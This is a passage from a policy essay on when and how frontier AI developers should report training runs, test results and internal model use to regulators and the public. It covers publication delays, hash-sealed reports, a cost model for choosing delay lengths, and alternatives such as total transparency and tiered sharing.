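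Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use their internal models. They admit that somebody still has to define a significant change. One option they discuss is to count any change that invalidates the company's published safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough to use. The company would then have to file a full report after a big jump in ability, but after a quarter with little change it could mostly confirm that its earlier argument still holds.

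A rule could combine these ideas and require a report when:

- the developer starts a training run that it expects to exceed a compute threshold, and again when the run ends;
- a test result passes a danger level that the regulator set in advance;
- staff begin using a new model for AI research or for the company's core systems;
- 90 days have passed since the last report.

The second trigger works only if companies have to run the tests. In 2025, METR urged the US government to lead in setting standards for how and when developers measure dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research.

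The rule also needs a penalty. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it and check its entry twice a year. The main enforcement tool is a requirement that businesses verify that any frontier model they use is on the register. That would put pressure on companies with models to sell, but it would have no effect on models that are never released. For those, the regulator would have to rely on fines, which the paper proposes setting as a percentage of annual turnover.

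### When the regulator and the public find out

Each kind of fact would have its own pair of deadlines:

| Fact | Regulator deadline | Publication deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start date and planned compute of a run | 2 weeks after the start | Release, or 180 days after the run ends if that is sooner |
| Total compute used | 2 weeks after the run ends | Same |
| Ordinary test scores | 2 weeks after the test | Release, or 180 days after the test if that is sooner |
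| Dangerous-capability result | 72 hours after the test | Short warning after 2 weeks; details once defenses are ready |
| Use inside the company | Every 90 days, or 2 weeks after a significant change | Summary 45 days after each report |
| Safety methods | With the next report | On filing, without details that help people evade safeguards |
| Training methods | When the regulator asks | None |

Suppose a company starts a large training run on 1 February 2027 and finishes it on 1 May. A test on 20 May shows that the model can break into well-defended networks, and the company releases the model on 1 August. The regulator must know about the run by 15 February and about the test result by 23 May. The public gets a short warning by 3 June, and on 1 August it gets the dates, the compute total and the ordinary scores.

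The 180-day limit is meant for cases where the company instead keeps the model for its own use. Here, it would have to publish the compute total by 28 October and the ordinary scores from 20 May by 16 November.

The two-week warning may be too quick for biological risks. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an industry document from the Frontier Model Forum, warns of "attention hazards", where a report gives people the idea of misusing AI in a particular way. It therefore sorts test results into three tiers, only one of them for the general public. A biological warning might have to be much vaguer than one about hacking, or go only to health authorities at first.

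### Keeping a fact secret for longer

A company that needs more time would apply for it before the publication deadline, much as a fund manager applies for confidential treatment. It would identify the passage it wants to withhold, explain what harm publication would do, and propose an expiry date. The regulator would announce that it had granted an extension, what general kind of information the extension covers, and when it ends.

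The rule also has to cover cases where the regulator doesn't answer an application, as the SEC sometimes didn't. For commercial secrets, the rule could require the company to publish if the regulator hasn't decided within 30 days. That would be reckless for instructions that might help somebody make a weapon, so those passages should stay secret and the application should go to a more senior official.

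Extensions for commercial reasons could last 90 days, with at most one renewal. Extensions for security reasons could have no limit on renewals, as long as an official approves each renewal.

### What ends the delay early

The delay should end early for facts that no longer need to be secret. These include facts that customers can measure themselves once the model is released, and facts that the company has already announced. If a company tells investors that a model does most of its research, it can't reasonably ask the regulator to keep that fact from everyone else. A serious incident should also end the delay for any fact that people need in order to protect themselves.

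It is harder to decide whether a delay should end when a rival matches the result. Once a second company has shown the same ability, the first has little left to hide, and in April 2026 a second company matched the first's hacking result within weeks. But the regulator may know of the second result only from a confidential report. If it then ended the first company's delay, that company could guess that a rival had caught up. The safer rule is to count only results that the rival has made public.

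### A sealed copy

A company that publishes a report six months after filing it could revise the report in the meantime. To rule this out, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the report on the day it files, as Anthropic did in April for unpatched software flaws.

Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of these hashes. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, one for each finding. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once the company has told the software's maintainer about the flaw, the entry also shows its severity. When the disclosure period ends, the entry adds the software's name and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays on the list with a note, so the company can't remove an embarrassing entry unnoticed.

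A weakness of the ledger is that the date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Under a legal rule, the regulator should record the date it received the hash.

A rival could guess the contents of a short report from its hash. If the sealed text were only a test score between 0.0 and 100.0 percent, there would be 1,001 possibilities, and a rival could quickly hash them all to find the match. The company therefore has to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string later. It should also hash each passage separately, so that if it publishes eight passages and keeps two secret, readers can check the eight immediately.

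A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the text, so the regulator still needs the power to inspect the company's records to check that the text was true.

### How long should a delay be?

The right length depends on how fast the harm from copying fades and how much the public loses while it waits. The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, and shows only how these quantities interact. Let the total cost of a delay of L days be:

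cost = A·exp(−L/τ) + cL

Here A is the loss from copying if the fact comes out at once, and τ is the number of days in which that loss shrinks to about 37 percent of its original size. The daily cost of public ignorance is c. Waiting one more day reduces the first term and adds c to the second. The total is lowest when the two changes cancel out, which gives:

best delay = τ·ln(A/(cτ))

If A is no larger than cτ, even the first day of waiting costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero. Some examples, with all costs in the same arbitrary units:

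| Case | A | τ | c | Best delay | Cost at best delay | Cost at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 72 days | 66 | 70 |
| Everything moves twice as fast | 100 | 30 | 1 | 36 days | 66 | 67 |
| Urgent warning | 100 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 227 |
| Secret that stays valuable | 100 | 365 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 111 |

In the starting case, the exact length of the delay doesn't matter much. The total loss is only about 5 percent higher with a 45-day delay than with the best one, and about 2 percent higher with a 90-day delay. But beyond 192 days, the public loses so much that immediate publication would be better. If AI progress speeds up, both effects shorten the best delay, so the law should let the regulator adjust the deadlines instead of fixing them for decades, as the SEC has done with Form 13F.

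The best delay in the last row is zero, even though the secret stays valuable, because waiting a day protects only about 0.27 units of its value at first, while the public loses 0.5. A fixed delay is therefore a poor tool for training methods. If the public hardly needs the fact, so that c is only 0.05, the best delay rises to 621 days. In practice, the choice for such secrets is often between publishing now and never publishing. The formula can't represent the second option, because it assumes the public's loss keeps growing for as long as the fact is withheld.

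The formula also treats every loss to the developer as a loss to society. If half of the 100 units go to its competitors and their customers, A falls to 50 and the best delay falls to 31 days. And the formula leaves out how news affects a race between companies. News could make them more reckless or help them keep an agreement to slow down.

The cost of ignorance also varies from day to day. A hospital that learns about a hacking model the day before an attack is much better off than one that learns the day after. Nobody has measured A, τ or c for any real fact about an AI model. The developer is best placed to estimate A, but it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. With τ at 60, doubling the claimed loss would extend the delay by 42 days.

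### How the rule could fail

Companies could arrange their work to avoid the triggers. If the compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then continue training it under a new name with another 9 × 10²⁵. To prevent this, the regulator should count all the compute that went into a model, including earlier stages.

Companies could also game reporting dates. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company report the average split of its computing between internal and public models over the month before publication. That is better than a figure for a single day, but if reports come every 90 days, the company could do its most sensitive work in the other two months. An average over the full 90 days would include that work.

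Not testing for dangerous results is a worse way to avoid reporting them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A publication delay might weaken this incentive a little, since bad results would come out later, but it wouldn't remove it. Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their reports.

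Renewals could turn a delay into permanent secrecy. A company can always give a reason for an extension, and an official who refuses one takes the blame if publication does harm. Officials who grant too many are rarely criticized, because outsiders can't see what was withheld. Limiting renewals for commercial secrets helps, as does publishing the number and age of each company's extensions. But companies might then relabel commercial secrets as security risks, which have no such limit, so an independent reviewer should check a sample of the security claims.

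Leaks are a serious danger because the regulator would hold secrets from every leading laboratory. Even careful organizations are targets, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, the regulator could keep only the hash and a short summary, and read the full report on the company's premises. The company would then have to preserve the original, and the regulator could use the hash to detect any later changes.

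Finally, the regulator may receive a warning and do nothing. Kolt and colleagues write that a government body must be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent, and that governments will have to build this combination of skills. The case for a delay depends heavily on whether they succeed. Suppose that in the starting case above, c is 0.5 only because a competent regulator protects the public during the delay, and would otherwise be 1.5. Without that protection, the best delay drops from 72 days to about 6.

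Outsiders could judge the regulator better if it had to publish quarterly figures on how many reports it received, how quickly it read them and how often it acted. A legislative committee or a court could also have access to the confidential reports.

### Publishing everything immediately

AI 2040, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends "total research transparency", in which almost all frontier AI research becomes public without delay. Developers would work in special data centers that keep the models' weights and some of the training data secret. Code, experiments and the written reasoning of AI systems would be available to anyone who asked for them. To make the weights harder to steal, the data centers would send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte file would take nearly 12 days, even if it used the whole connection.

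The plan's proponents expect this to improve regulation. Today the experts who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it. If everyone could see the evidence, academics and competitors could find mistakes in a company's safety case, and courts could judge whether a regulator had treated the company fairly. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods, since their competitors would immediately have access to any discovery.

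The cost is that more methods would reach secret projects. The plan compares three arrangements and gives a very rough guess of the share of AI algorithms that would leak under each:

| Arrangement | What leaves the data center | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, model weights, and researchers going home | 47% |
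| Algorithmic security | Model weights only; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |

The middle arrangement is the closest to a publication delay, because auditors see more than the public does. If the guess is right, nearly half of the methods leak anyway, and full openness raises that share by only 20 percentage points. That would weaken the case for protecting training methods at all. But the plan's makers say they aren't security experts, and the figures don't show how quickly the methods would leak, which matters because a method that leaks after two years has still given its inventor a long lead.

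The plan also assumes a deal between the United States and China that limits how fast companies can develop new algorithms. Without that deal, publishing everything would help followers catch up and wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down. Another drawback, which the plan acknowledges, is that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they couldn't hide the results.

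*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* calls total transparency burdensome and impossible without a sweeping international agreement. It proposes instead that each laboratory be required to offer its internal models to researchers at other laboratories. A company that built an excellent coding model would have to let its rivals use it too, so it would gain less from automating its own research. The SEC worries that free-riding discourages research, but this policy is intended to discourage some research. The essay concedes that the policy would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping companies that have fallen behind.

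Both ideas would let outsiders try the model on new problems, which they can't do with any report, including one of delayed test scores. *Model access for third parties* (2026) argues that even a lag between internal and public access can substantially hinder outsiders.

### Publishing compute every day

A much narrower rule for immediate disclosure would require each laboratory to publish its audited compute use every day, with separate figures for training models and running them. The rule is meant to let competitors watch each other and raise the alarm if one suddenly uses far more compute. Auditors could check these figures more easily than a company's opinion of its own risks, and the rule would need no new science.

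Rivals could also use daily figures to guess a model's release date, since a sharp fall in training compute could show that a run had just ended. Charnock and colleagues fear that a competitor that sees a sudden increase may match it instead of warning others. A company could also hide a research project among the computing it uses to serve customers. The proposal relies on severe penalties for executives to prevent this.

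Monthly or quarterly averages would hide exactly when a run ended but still show whether a company was shifting resources toward research. They would give less warning of a company racing ahead in secret over a few weeks. Anyone who thinks that is the main danger has a strong reason to prefer the daily version.

### Publishing the ability but not the method

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about a California AI bill, but in October 2024 they set out a compromise in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Both wanted the public to hear when a company first observes a major new capability. The company would only have to say that it had reached the capability, without explaining how. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

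They would also have companies publish their safety cases, with redactions to protect intellectual property. The safety cases wouldn't need government approval. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, similarly says that laboratories needn't share everything about their unreleased models but should publish policies on how they will disclose dangerous capabilities.

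The design above uses this idea for its two-week warning about dangerous capabilities. A company would lose more by announcing a commercially valuable capability that nobody had thought possible.

The proposal also lets each company's safety plan define what counts as a major capability. A company could set a high threshold and rarely have anything to announce. A regulator that set one threshold for all companies would avoid this, though it might be slow to add new kinds of danger.

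### Reporting only to trusted bodies

Kolt and colleagues propose that access to information should depend on its type. Only governments would get the details of training runs, such as architecture, data and compute. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see test results, incidents and safety measures. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith.

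Sharing information only with trusted insiders protects commercial secrets better than a delay does, since the most sensitive facts never have to be made public. It also spreads safety lessons quickly among the companies that can use them. But the public has to trust that the insiders are doing their jobs. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies made a similar voluntary promise. As Belfield quotes it, they may keep information from the public if releasing it would do disproportionate commercial harm, but should share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. The promise sets no date for releasing the withheld information to the public.

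METR has tried a version of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a joint public report. The companies decided which of their private facts METR could publish, but they had no right to veto the public report.

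METR acknowledges that any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information, and that it mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also says that its dependence on good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important to the assessment. A regulator with legal powers would have less need to stay on good terms with the companies.

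Even so, a reader with special access can correct a company in public. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its evaluators saw five passages missing from the public version. Outsiders without this access couldn't have known whether those passages provided the missing support.

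Confidentiality can also stop recipients from helping others. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that the partners who first received Anthropic's hacking model had asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later changed the agreements so that key information could reach more defenders. Any tiered system needs a similar way to pass on urgent warnings.

A rule could combine tiered reporting with a publication delay. It could send each fact to the trusted group first and set a date for publishing it, so that the public could eventually check how the group had handled it.

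### Totals and permanent redactions

A regulator could also publish combined results and never release the individual reports. METR's joint report partly does this, since it avoids inviting comparisons between companies. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from reports that go to other developers and experts, but note that readers may recognize a company from the tests it ran.

Publishing an index can reveal less than publishing a total. If a company's internal computing rises from 5 to 7 units, the regulator could report only a 40 percent increase. Competitors would learn the direction and pace of the change, but not the amount. That may be enough to show that a race is speeding up, but publishing it can also start a race.

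Redaction with no end date, which current AI laws allow, takes the least work to administer because nobody has to process an application. It is also the right choice for information that stays dangerous, such as a way around a model's safeguards or the details of a test on making a virus.

The European Union's chemicals register takes this approach with commercial secrets. McKernon and colleagues explain that the public can see how to classify and label a chemical, while its full composition and manufacturing process stay confidential. Companies know in advance which facts will remain secret, so they have less reason to argue over each one.

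If redactions are permanent, outsiders never learn whether the company cut too much. A rule could therefore make every redaction expire by default, exempting only the kinds of information that stay dangerous. A company that removed an embarrassing passage in 2027 by calling it a trade secret would then know that readers might see it in 2028.
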